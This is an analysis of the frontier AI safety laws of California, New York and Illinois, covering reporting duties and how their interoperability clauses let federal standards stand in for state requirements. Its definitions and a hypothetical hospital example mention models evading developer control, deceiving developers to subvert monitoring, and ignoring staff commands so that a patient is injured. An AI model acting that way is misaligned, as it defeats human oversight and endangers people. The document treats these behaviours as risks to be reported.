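# How federal standards can satisfy the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

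## What the three state laws require, and where federal standards come in

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York and Illinois each have a law that requires the companies building these models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious safety incidents to a state agency. Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive law, but the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* that the three states wrote theirs with future federal rules in mind. Each law contains an interoperability clause, which lets a developer meet certain state duties by complying with a federal standard that the state has recognised. The clauses refer to a "federal law, regulation, or guidance document", so the standard can be voluntary guidance or a binding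 rule.

California was the first of the three states to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. In a memorandum accompanying it, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that she had agreed on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the changes as aligning the act with California's law. The rewritten act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the first version. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect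 on January 1, 2027.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, Illinois's SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*; Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its two heaviest duties, a published safety framework and a yearly audit, begin on January 1, 2028.

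### Which developers the laws cover

The later two legislatures borrowed most of California's definitions almost word for word, so one account serves for all three states.

The laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning elementary calculations such as additions and multiplications. A foundation model is an AI model that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

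A frontier developer is any person, including a company, that trains or starts training a frontier model. All three definitions also require the person's own training to use computing power on that scale, though in California and New York intending to use that much is enough. This condition seems to exclude a business that only lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, and the revenue doesn't have to come from AI. A frontier developer with $20 million in revenue therefore counts as large if its parent company has $600 million. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

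New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Any widely available model will meet that condition. The act exempts the Empire AI research consortium, as well as accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The duties revolve around catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

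- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human supervision, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Even at that scale, the definition excludes risk that arises when a model merely repeats information people could find elsewhere in much the same form, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and risk from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each would not meet the threshold, even though they would cost $2 billion in total.

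A critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report to the state. The laws list four:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its output), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
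4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception of the developer is the only item on the list that a developer must report before any harm occurs. The other items require different amounts of harm. Suppose a hospital lets a frontier model adjust its infusion pumps, the model stops responding to staff commands, and an overdose injures one patient. The developer must report this as loss of control causing bodily injury, even though one victim is far fewer than 50.

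Suppose that an unsupervised model breaks into a retailer's servers and copies the customer records, which costs the retailer $5 million but physically harms nobody. An unsupervised cyberattack is among the listed forms of catastrophic conduct, but the loss is far below $1 billion. Unless the model also deceived its own developer in the way described above, the developer has no incident to report.

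California's list of duties may grow. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the act, thought California was mistaken to choose a narrower law. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, a broader bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On November 18, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

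### What developers must do

The main duties under the enacted texts are as follows. "Large" marks those that bind only large frontier developers.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier AI framework (large) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
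| Transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical safety incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (large) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, if the regulator agrees to the other schedule | Same as New York |
| Independent audit (large) | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
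| Registration (large) | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty (large) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The frontier AI framework is a published document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights and its response to incidents. Another is the risk from models the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight mechanisms. The developer must review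 the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

None of the states sets an acceptable level of risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, and the law then requires it to follow them. A large frontier developer that departs from its framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that conceals an incident. A company that promises little in its framework therefore has fewer ways to violate it, but the framework is public, and New York requires it to describe the company's methods "in detail", a phrase that the California and Illinois laws do not use.

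Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under the framework. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable. In all three states, a developer can put the information in the system card or model card, the technical document that companies commonly publish alongside a model.

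The Illinois act delays only its framework and audit requirements until 2028. Transparency reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries are due from January 1, 2027. During 2027, the act therefore calls for summaries of assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. This makes little practical difference, because a large frontier developer will already have a framework for California, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustment for Illinois.

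The states set different deadlines for incident reports and start counting from different moments. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's law lists both that moment and the moment the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company with good grounds for suspicion on a Monday morning should therefore plan to report to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning, even if its investigation has barely begun, since it can amend the report later.

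A developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must report it within 24 hours to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be the state's AI regulator.

All three laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The public instead gets yearly reports with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

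Illinois goes furthest with its audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins calls the first such mandate in the United States. Each year a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has substantially complied with the act's framework, transparency and related requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. It gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can insist that it read them on the premises or take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the regulator and the Attorney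 General. California and New York require only that the framework describe how the developer uses third parties, so the developer decides how much outside checking to have.

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with their business names, addresses, owners and contact people, and to pay a share of the regulator's costs. New York's regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), has opened registration ahead of the January 1 deadline, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November. The office has broad power to write rules, and the act allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York's duties could expand without a new statute.

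California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees who work on safety-incident risk if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or to certain people within the company. New York's rewritten RAISE Act has no such section.

Each state's Attorney General enforces the main duties and can sue for civil penalties. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. The penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but none of the three penalty sections sets a fine for failing to do so. New York and Illinois can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

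### How the interoperability clause works

A developer in all three states faces three incident-reporting duties with two different deadlines, and a federal duty could be added later. The interoperability clause lets a developer satisfy state and federal requirements together through designation, declaration and deemed compliance. In designation, the state agency formally recognizes that a federal standard meets the clause's conditions. The main condition is that the standard's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents be stricter than the state's own or "substantially equivalent" to them, a phrase that none of the laws defines. Illinois also looks for equivalent independent audits. A developer that wants to use the designated standard then files a declaration with the agency that it intends to comply through that standard. Under deemed compliance, the state treats the developer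 as having met the corresponding state duties to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Those duties are narrower in California and New York than in Illinois. For example, if California designated a federal rule that required reports of the same incidents within ten days, a developer that had filed its declaration and reported to the federal agency on time would also have met California's 15-day deadline. If it missed the federal deadline, it would have violated California law.

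Under preemption, by contrast, valid federal law displaces state law whether or not the state agrees. This happens when the two conflict or when Congress has said that the federal law displaces the state law. Under an interoperability clause, the state law stays in force, and a state agency decides which federal standards can satisfy it.

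## Why lawmakers wrote the clauses, and the alternatives they had

California's legislature put the first interoperability clause into SB 53 in the last weeks of its 2025 session, when AI companies were asking for one national standard and Congress had not set one. New York adopted much the same clause in March 2026. Illinois passed a broader one that May, while a rival bill that gave state officials no say over federal standards was pending in its Senate.

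### California adds the clause late

SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024, although he wrote in his veto message that California might have to act alone, "especially absent federal action by Congress". He then commissioned an expert report on frontier models, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations.

In July 2025, California's SB 53 still had no interoperability clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a July 16 hearing, describes a duty to report incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The bill mentioned federal rules mainly as something the Attorney General should consider when updating the definition of covered developers.

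The clause was in the text by September 5, when the Assembly amended the bill so heavily that it went back to the same committee for another hearing. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists a new power for the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. Committee staff wrote that this power might lay the groundwork for a national standard for reporting AI incidents. By then the bill also no longer required independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The committee described those two changes as concessions to the bill's opponents but did not list the new clause among them. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on September 12, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

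It is unclear who asked for the clause. The closest known request came from OpenAI (2025), which wrote to Newsom on August 12, about three weeks before the amendments. The company wanted California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or had signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's AI Code of Practice. OpenAI had already signed the EU code and committed to working with CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating frontier models, so it would probably have qualified at once.

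California gave the company much less than that. The clause covers only incident reporting, does not mention the EU, and requires a state agency to judge the federal standard first. The timing makes it plausible that the letter had some influence, but the idea may also have come from the governor's office. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". The main business groups seem a less likely source, because the objections that the committee quoted from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations concerned trade secrets, whistleblowers, penalties and the focus on large companies.

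In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) explained why he wanted the clause. If Washington adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", he wrote, California would need to align its law with them so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". He said SB 53 met this obligation by authorising a "compliance pathway" for incident reporting. He asked the Legislature to monitor federal developments and make any further alignment later, without lowering the standard set by SB 53. California would therefore need a new statute before developers could use a federal standard on safety frameworks or transparency reports in place of those state duties.

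OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53, but it welcomed what it called "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", Fortune (2025) reported. That description overstated the clause, which covers only one duty. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had supported the bill. It told the committee that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. Both companies preferred federal rules, but they differed over whether a state should legislate in the meantime.

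### New York follows California's text

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 had its clause. That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it required developers to have a safety protocol in place before releasing a model. The technology industry lobbied against it, and Governor Hochul took nearly all the time she had before signing, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

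The 2026 rewrite replaced this text with one close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the rewrite changed the definition of large developers from one based on computing power to California's revenue test, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The interoperability clause also follows California's design and again covers only incident reporting.

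New York, however, kept its 72-hour reporting deadline. A federal rule requiring reports within ten days would be stricter than California's 15-day deadline but much looser than New York's. The two states could therefore apply nearly the same clause to the same rule and reach different conclusions.

Hochul said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, also welcomed the alignment between the states. He said the law had "raised the floor" for AI safety legislation and hoped for more legislation on top of it. OpenAI's Chief Global Affairs Officer, Chris Lehane, called the combination of the New York and California laws a big step in the right direction, but thought a single national standard set by Congress would be best.

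### Illinois considers other designs

Illinois lawmakers had other approaches to consider. On February 4, 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, published a transparency report at release, and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm had to involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model also had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it.

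A developer with a broadly similar safety protocol could meet these conditions in another way, by doing one of two things:

- It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article on codes of practice.
- It could make an agreement with a federal agency that gave the agency access to its frontier models, supported evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about evaluations of publicly released models.

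OpenAI had proposed the same two routes to Newsom six months earlier. A developer that chose the federal route had to certify to the Attorney General that its agreement qualified, but the bill gave the Attorney General no power to approve or reject it. Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework also counted, so a developer that already obeyed SB 53 could have claimed the Illinois protection with little or no extra work. The whole act would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers.

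OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have blocked negligence claims against developers, the usual basis for suing over an accident, but left them liable for intentional and reckless harm. Fortune (2026) reported that Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", though "all" was an exaggeration. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) is a February 18 referral to a panel on AI and social media.

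Another Illinois proposal stayed closer to California's design but gave the state wider powers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have let the Attorney General accept compliance with a federal standard or another state's law in place of any provision that a rule specified. The substitute had to be substantially equivalent to that provision or offer more protection against catastrophic risk. Reporting to another state would never have replaced reporting to Illinois, and the Attorney General could have required developers to keep reporting to Illinois even if they already reported to a federal agency.

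SB 315, the bill that became law, had been idle since April 2025 when the Senate revived it in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed four floor amendments between May 11 and May 21. On May 21 the Senate adopted all four and passed the bill 52 to 5. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, and Cunningham, the sponsor of SB 3444, signed on as a chief co-sponsor the same day.

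SB 315 kept recognition by a state agency but extended it beyond incident reporting to the frontier AI framework and the independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster. The new audit duty is a likely reason for the wider clause. Audits are expensive, and if Congress later required a federal audit, a clause limited to incident reports would leave a developer paying for two.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. At the signing, Governor Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", and Edly-Allen said Illinois was unwilling to wait for them, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice.

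### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI now called building national policy through the states "reverse federalism." Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described it as Lehane's backup plan while Congress was deadlocked. He wanted to persuade a "critical mass" of states to pass AI safety laws that the industry could accept. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois approach with its mandatory audits. Weeks earlier, the company had backed SB 3444, which required no audits.

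Lehane (2026) set out the plan in more detail in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He argued that states should pass laws that mirror one another, creating "a de facto national standard" that Congress can later adopt. The essential elements are a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warned against adding much else, because differences between states would bring back the patchwork the plan was meant to avoid.

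Interoperability clauses fit the plan, although they are not among Lehane's essential elements. Reverse federalism makes the state laws similar, and the clauses let each state accept a federal standard that resembles its own law. If Congress copies the requirements the states have in common, its standard is more likely to meet the clauses' test of substantial equivalence.

The clauses fit less well with another of Lehane's arguments. He wrote that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts with access to classified systems can do better. A state agency can judge a federal reporting deadline by comparing two numbers, but judging a standard for assessing catastrophic risk could require the technical expertise that Lehane wants to leave to the federal government.

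### What each design gives the state and the developer

The three enacted laws rely on recognition by a state agency. SB 3444 combined the two other designs, automatic recognition and automatic expiry.

| Design | Who decides whether the federal rules are enough | What the state gets | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition by a state agency | The agency, once it can read the federal standard | The power to refuse a weak standard | One set of rules for the duties covered, but only after the agency acts |
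| Automatic recognition | The legislature, in advance | Little administrative work, but no later check on quality | A known route to compliance from the first day |
| Automatic expiry | No state official; a court if someone disputes it | No duplicate system to run, and no oversight of its own | No state duties under the act, but no protection under it either |

Suppose Congress required developers to report the incidents covered by SB 53 within 30 days, twice the state's 15-day limit. If SB 53 used agency recognition, the Office of Emergency Services could refuse to designate the federal rule because of its longer deadline, and developers would have to meet both deadlines. If SB 53 automatically recognised any federal reporting rule, the 30-day deadline would replace the 15-day one as soon as it took effect, without any Californian official deciding that the longer wait was acceptable.

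An expiry clause would displace the most state law. The one in SB 3444 referred to "overlapping" requirements without specifying how strict they had to be. If SB 53 had the same wording, a single federal reporting rule could arguably end the whole act, including the duty to publish a safety framework, even if no federal law required one.

Automatic recognition also carries the risk that an outside standard may change after the legislature has examined it and named it in a statute. SB 3444 referred to the EU's requirements without specifying a version or a minimum level of protection. If the EU had later weakened them, a developer could have argued that the weaker version was enough for Illinois. A state agency could respond to such a change by withdrawing its recognition, but under SB 3444 the legislature would have had to amend the law.

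Developers have reason to prefer the automatic designs, since an agency may take months to recognise a standard or never do so. But the expiry provision in SB 3444 could have hurt the companies the bill was meant to help. The act's main effect was to protect developers from lawsuits, and that protection would have ended when the act expired. A federal law that required safety reports but did not cover liability could have left developers with new federal duties and without their Illinois defence.

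## Which state duties a federal standard can replace

A state agency decides which federal standards are good enough, but the wording of each statute determines which state duties they can replace. The most important words are those that follow the phrase "deemed in compliance with".

| State | Location of the clause | "Deemed in compliance with" | Developers' duties in the part named |
|---|---|---|---|
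| California | Business and Professions Code § 22757.13 | "this section" | Incident reports within 15 days; 24-hour notices of imminent danger |
| New York | General Business Law § 1422 | "subdivision three of this section" | Incident reports within 72 hours; 24-hour notices of imminent danger |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act § 17 | "this Act" | Every duty in the act |

Under all three clauses, a developer is in compliance "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. This qualification matters little in California and New York, because their clauses cover few duties. In Illinois, it could determine whether a federal standard replaces the whole act or only part of it.

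### California and New York

California's § 22757.13 (full text at Counsel Stack, a legal database) mostly describes the work of the Office of Emergency Services. It gives developers only two duties, the 15-day incident report and the 24-hour notice, and a federal standard can replace both.

A large frontier developer that reports incidents through a federal standard must still send California its summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The incident-reporting section tells the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a confidential way of receiving these summaries, but the duty to send them comes from subdivision (d) of the preceding section, as Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) shows. Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, cites the same subdivision.

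Section 22757.12 also contains the duties to publish a frontier AI framework and transparency reports, and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. All of these remain, as do the whistleblower protections, which SB 53 places in a different code, the Labor Code, from § 1107 onward (full text in LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

California's whistleblower protections also cover violations of the federal standard. A developer that fails to meet a designated standard violates the same chapter that contains the state's own duties, and the Labor Code protects safety employees who disclose a violation of that chapter. A safety engineer who tells the Attorney General that the company hid an incident from a federal agency would have the same protection as one who reports a breach of California's own rules.

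New York reaches nearly the same result as California with a different layout. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts the duty to send internal-use summaries in § 1422, the same section as incident reporting. Its clause on federal standards applies to subdivision three, which contains only the incident report, the 24-hour notice and the option to amend a report. The summaries are in subdivision two, so they remain due even if a federal standard replaces incident reporting. If New York had copied California's words "this section", such a standard could have replaced the summaries as well.

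The drafters probably moved the summaries late in the drafting. The provision that exempts them from public-records requests still refers to § 1421, where the duty would be if New York had followed California's layout. The drafters preserved the summaries when they narrowed the clause, whether or not they had them in mind.

A federal standard cannot replace the New York duties in § 1421 (frameworks, transparency reports and the ban on false statements) or § 1428 (registration and cost-sharing). Nor can it replace any new reporting duty that New York's AI office creates by rule, unless the office writes the duty into the incident-reporting rules of subdivision three. The act lists "post-critical safety incident information" as one possible subject. If the office required a follow-up report a month after each incident, a developer using a federal standard would probably still have to send that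 report to New York, even though it had sent the original report to the federal government.

In both states, it is unclear whether a federal rule could replace the 24-hour notice without having a similar requirement. Suppose a state designated a federal rule that required every incident report within 48 hours but had no faster deadline for emergencies. Read literally, the clause would treat a developer that met the 48-hour deadline as having complied with the whole section or subdivision, including the 24-hour notice. But the clause could also be read to count the developer as compliant only "to the extent" that the federal rule has a matching requirement, in which case the 24-hour notice would still apply. The developer would have little reason to test which reading is correct, since a single call to a suitable authority such as the FBI could satisfy the notice requirement in all three states.

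Smaller frontier developers can also use the clauses, and fewer state duties remain for them when they do. In New York, a small developer that reports incidents through a federal standard would still have to publish a basic transparency report with each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California, it would also have to comply with the whistleblower protections.

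Federal standards have two other roles in California's law, but neither replaces a duty. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national standards, so a federal guide to testing models could supply much of the content, but the developer would still have to publish and follow the framework. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, and align them with federal definitions where that fits the law's purposes. If the Legislature adopted a definition aligned in this way, federal law would influence who has duties in California, but not which duties a federal standard could satisfy.

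### How Illinois came to write "this Act"

Illinois began with California's wording. SB 3312, which Senator Edly-Allen introduced in February 2026, deemed developers in compliance "with this Section", meaning the section on incident reporting. The drafters followed California so closely that the text the Illinois General Assembly published referred to incident reporting "to the State of California".

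Edly-Allen's first amendment to SB 315, filed on May 11 (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026), corrected the name of the state but kept the clause on federal standards in the incident-reporting section. The amendment already required annual audits, but a federal standard could not have replaced them.

Eight days later, the second amendment (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026) moved the clause to a new § 17 and replaced "this Section" with "this Act". It also added the condition that a federal standard must require independent audits, and created the registration duty in § 18. The enacted law has the same wording.

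The change clearly extended the clause beyond incident reports. How far is much less clear, because "this Act" covers duties that a federal safety standard might not include, such as registering with the state and giving employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

### The broad reading: a federal standard replaces the whole act

On the broad reading, a developer that meets the designated federal standard has complied with the whole Illinois act. It owes the state no transparency reports, internal-use summaries or registration fees, and it cannot violate the act's whistleblower section.

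The best evidence for reading § 17 broadly is its wording. It refers to "this Act", although the drafters could have named particular sections. They used narrower terms elsewhere. The act limits the yearly audit to the requirements of "this Section", and it deems a developer that publishes its transparency report inside a model card "in compliance with the applicable paragraph". The declaration provision also uses the broad term, referring to a developer that "intends to comply with this Act" through a federal standard.

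The amendments support this reading too. The same document added the words "this Act" and the registration duty, so the drafters knew, or should have known, that the clause would cover registration. The change may also reflect a bargain in which Illinois demanded more of a federal standard than the other two states do and offered developers more in return.

The phrase "to the extent" also fits the broad reading, because it could measure how much of the federal standard a developer meets. A developer that meets the entire standard would get complete protection, and one that meets only part of it would get partial protection.

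### The narrow reading: a federal standard replaces only matching duties

Under the narrow reading of "to the extent", a federal standard replaces a state duty only if it contains a matching one. A federal audit can replace the Illinois audit, and a federal incident report can replace the Illinois incident report, but the Illinois whistleblower section still applies if the federal standard has no whistleblower rules.

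The narrow reading makes partial compliance much easier to measure. If a developer submits its federal audit but misses a federal deadline for reporting an incident, it has complied with the Illinois audit duty but not the reporting duty. Under the broad reading, someone would also have to decide how much the late report reduces the developer's compliance with the whistleblower section, and there is no sensible way to calculate that.

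Other parts of the act also support the narrow reading. Section 18 bars large frontier developers from operating in Illinois without a disclosure statement "except as otherwise provided in this Section". This allows only exceptions in § 18 itself, and the interoperability clause is in § 17. A supporter of the broad reading could answer that § 17 creates no exception but treats the developer as having filed a statement. But § 18 also requires the state to publish a list of developers that have filed statements and to charge them for running the act, and both are hard to do when a developer hasn't actually filed one.

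Another, more modest explanation for the change from "this Section" to "this Act" is that the drafters had to replace the words when they moved the clause into § 17. There, "this Section" would have meant § 17, which contains none of the duties that a developer wants to satisfy, and "this Act" was the simplest substitute. The drafters also used "this Act" loosely elsewhere in § 17, where a federal standard's incident reporting must be close to what "this Act" requires, although only § 15 deals with incident reporting.

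The whistleblower section provides the most practical argument against the broad reading. Section 17 does not require a federal standard to protect employees, so on that reading Illinois could designate a standard without such protection, and a developer could then remove its employees' rights under the act by filing a declaration. Employees would keep any protection they have under the separate Illinois Whistleblower Act. But legislators are unlikely to have written detailed new protections and let employers escape them through a clause that never mentions employees.

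The narrow reading seems better. It gives "to the extent" a workable meaning and leaves § 18 intact, although it implies that the drafters chose a broader term than they needed. The act is not yet in force, so no court has had to choose between the readings. The state agency that designates a standard could explain on its website which duties it considers covered. It must consult the Attorney General, who is also the only official who can sue for the act's main penalties. If the two agreed, their view would matter a great deal in practice, but a court could still disagree.

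The two readings lead to the following results. "Depends" means that the federal standard replaces the duty only if it covers the same matter.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois, narrow reading | Illinois, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Replaceable | Replaceable | Replaceable | Replaceable |
| 24-hour notices | Replaceable | Replaceable | Depends | Replaceable |
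| Internal-use summaries | Remain | Remain | Depends | Replaceable |
| Frontier AI framework | Remains | Remains | Depends | Replaceable |
| Transparency reports | Remain | Remain | Depends | Replaceable |
| Independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | Replaceable, perhaps only in part | Replaceable |
| Whistleblower protections | Remain | No such duty | Depends | Replaceable |
| Registration and fees | No such duty | Remain | Remain | Replaceable |

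A federal audit may replace only part of the Illinois audit because the two can differ in scope. An Illinois auditor checks compliance with all of § 10, which covers transparency reports and internal-use summaries as well as the framework. Section 17 requires only a federal audit of risk assessment and incident reporting. On the narrow reading, a developer might still need an Illinois audit of its transparency reports if its federal auditor did not review them.

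### Where law firms' summaries differ from the statutes

Several law firms have summarised the clauses for their clients, and small changes in wording greatly alter the meaning of the Illinois clause in particular. In July, Morrison Foerster wrote that a developer would comply with the "corresponding requirements of the Act". The word "corresponding" is not in § 17, and adding it assumes the narrow reading. In September, the firm listed the duties covered in Illinois as the framework, the audit and incident reporting, but the statute has no such list. These items resemble the conditions that a federal standard must meet before Illinois can designate it, and those conditions do not necessarily determine which duties the standard replaces. The term "framework obligations" is also ambiguous, because § 10 of the act is headed "Frontier AI framework" but contains several other duties.

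The September article also describes the states as keeping authority over which state obligations federal compliance may satisfy, but that authority belongs to the legislatures, not the agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services can choose whether to designate a federal standard, but it cannot extend the clause to transparency reports, however good the federal rules on them are.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini correctly reads the California and New York clauses as covering only incident reporting. The Illinois clause is broader because it refers to "this Act" rather than to incident reporting alone. The firm instead calls it "broader" because a federal standard must also match the state's risk assessment and audit duties, but extra conditions only make a standard harder to designate. The firm also writes that a developer is compliant "only to the extent" that it meets the federal standard.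 The word "only" is not in the statute, and it makes the qualification sound firmer than it is.

Other summaries omit the qualification and so lean toward the broad reading. Latham & Watkins describes a developer as in compliance "with Illinois law", and Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* states that compliance with federal law satisfies Illinois law. Both go further than even the broad reading allows, because the clause covers only one act, and § 30 of that act preserves a developer's duties under every other law.

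California's Labor Code already requires anonymous internal reporting with monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also mistakenly presents this as an Illinois addition to California's whistleblower rules. A developer that no longer had to follow the Illinois requirement would therefore still need the same system for its employees in California.

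### What one developer must still do

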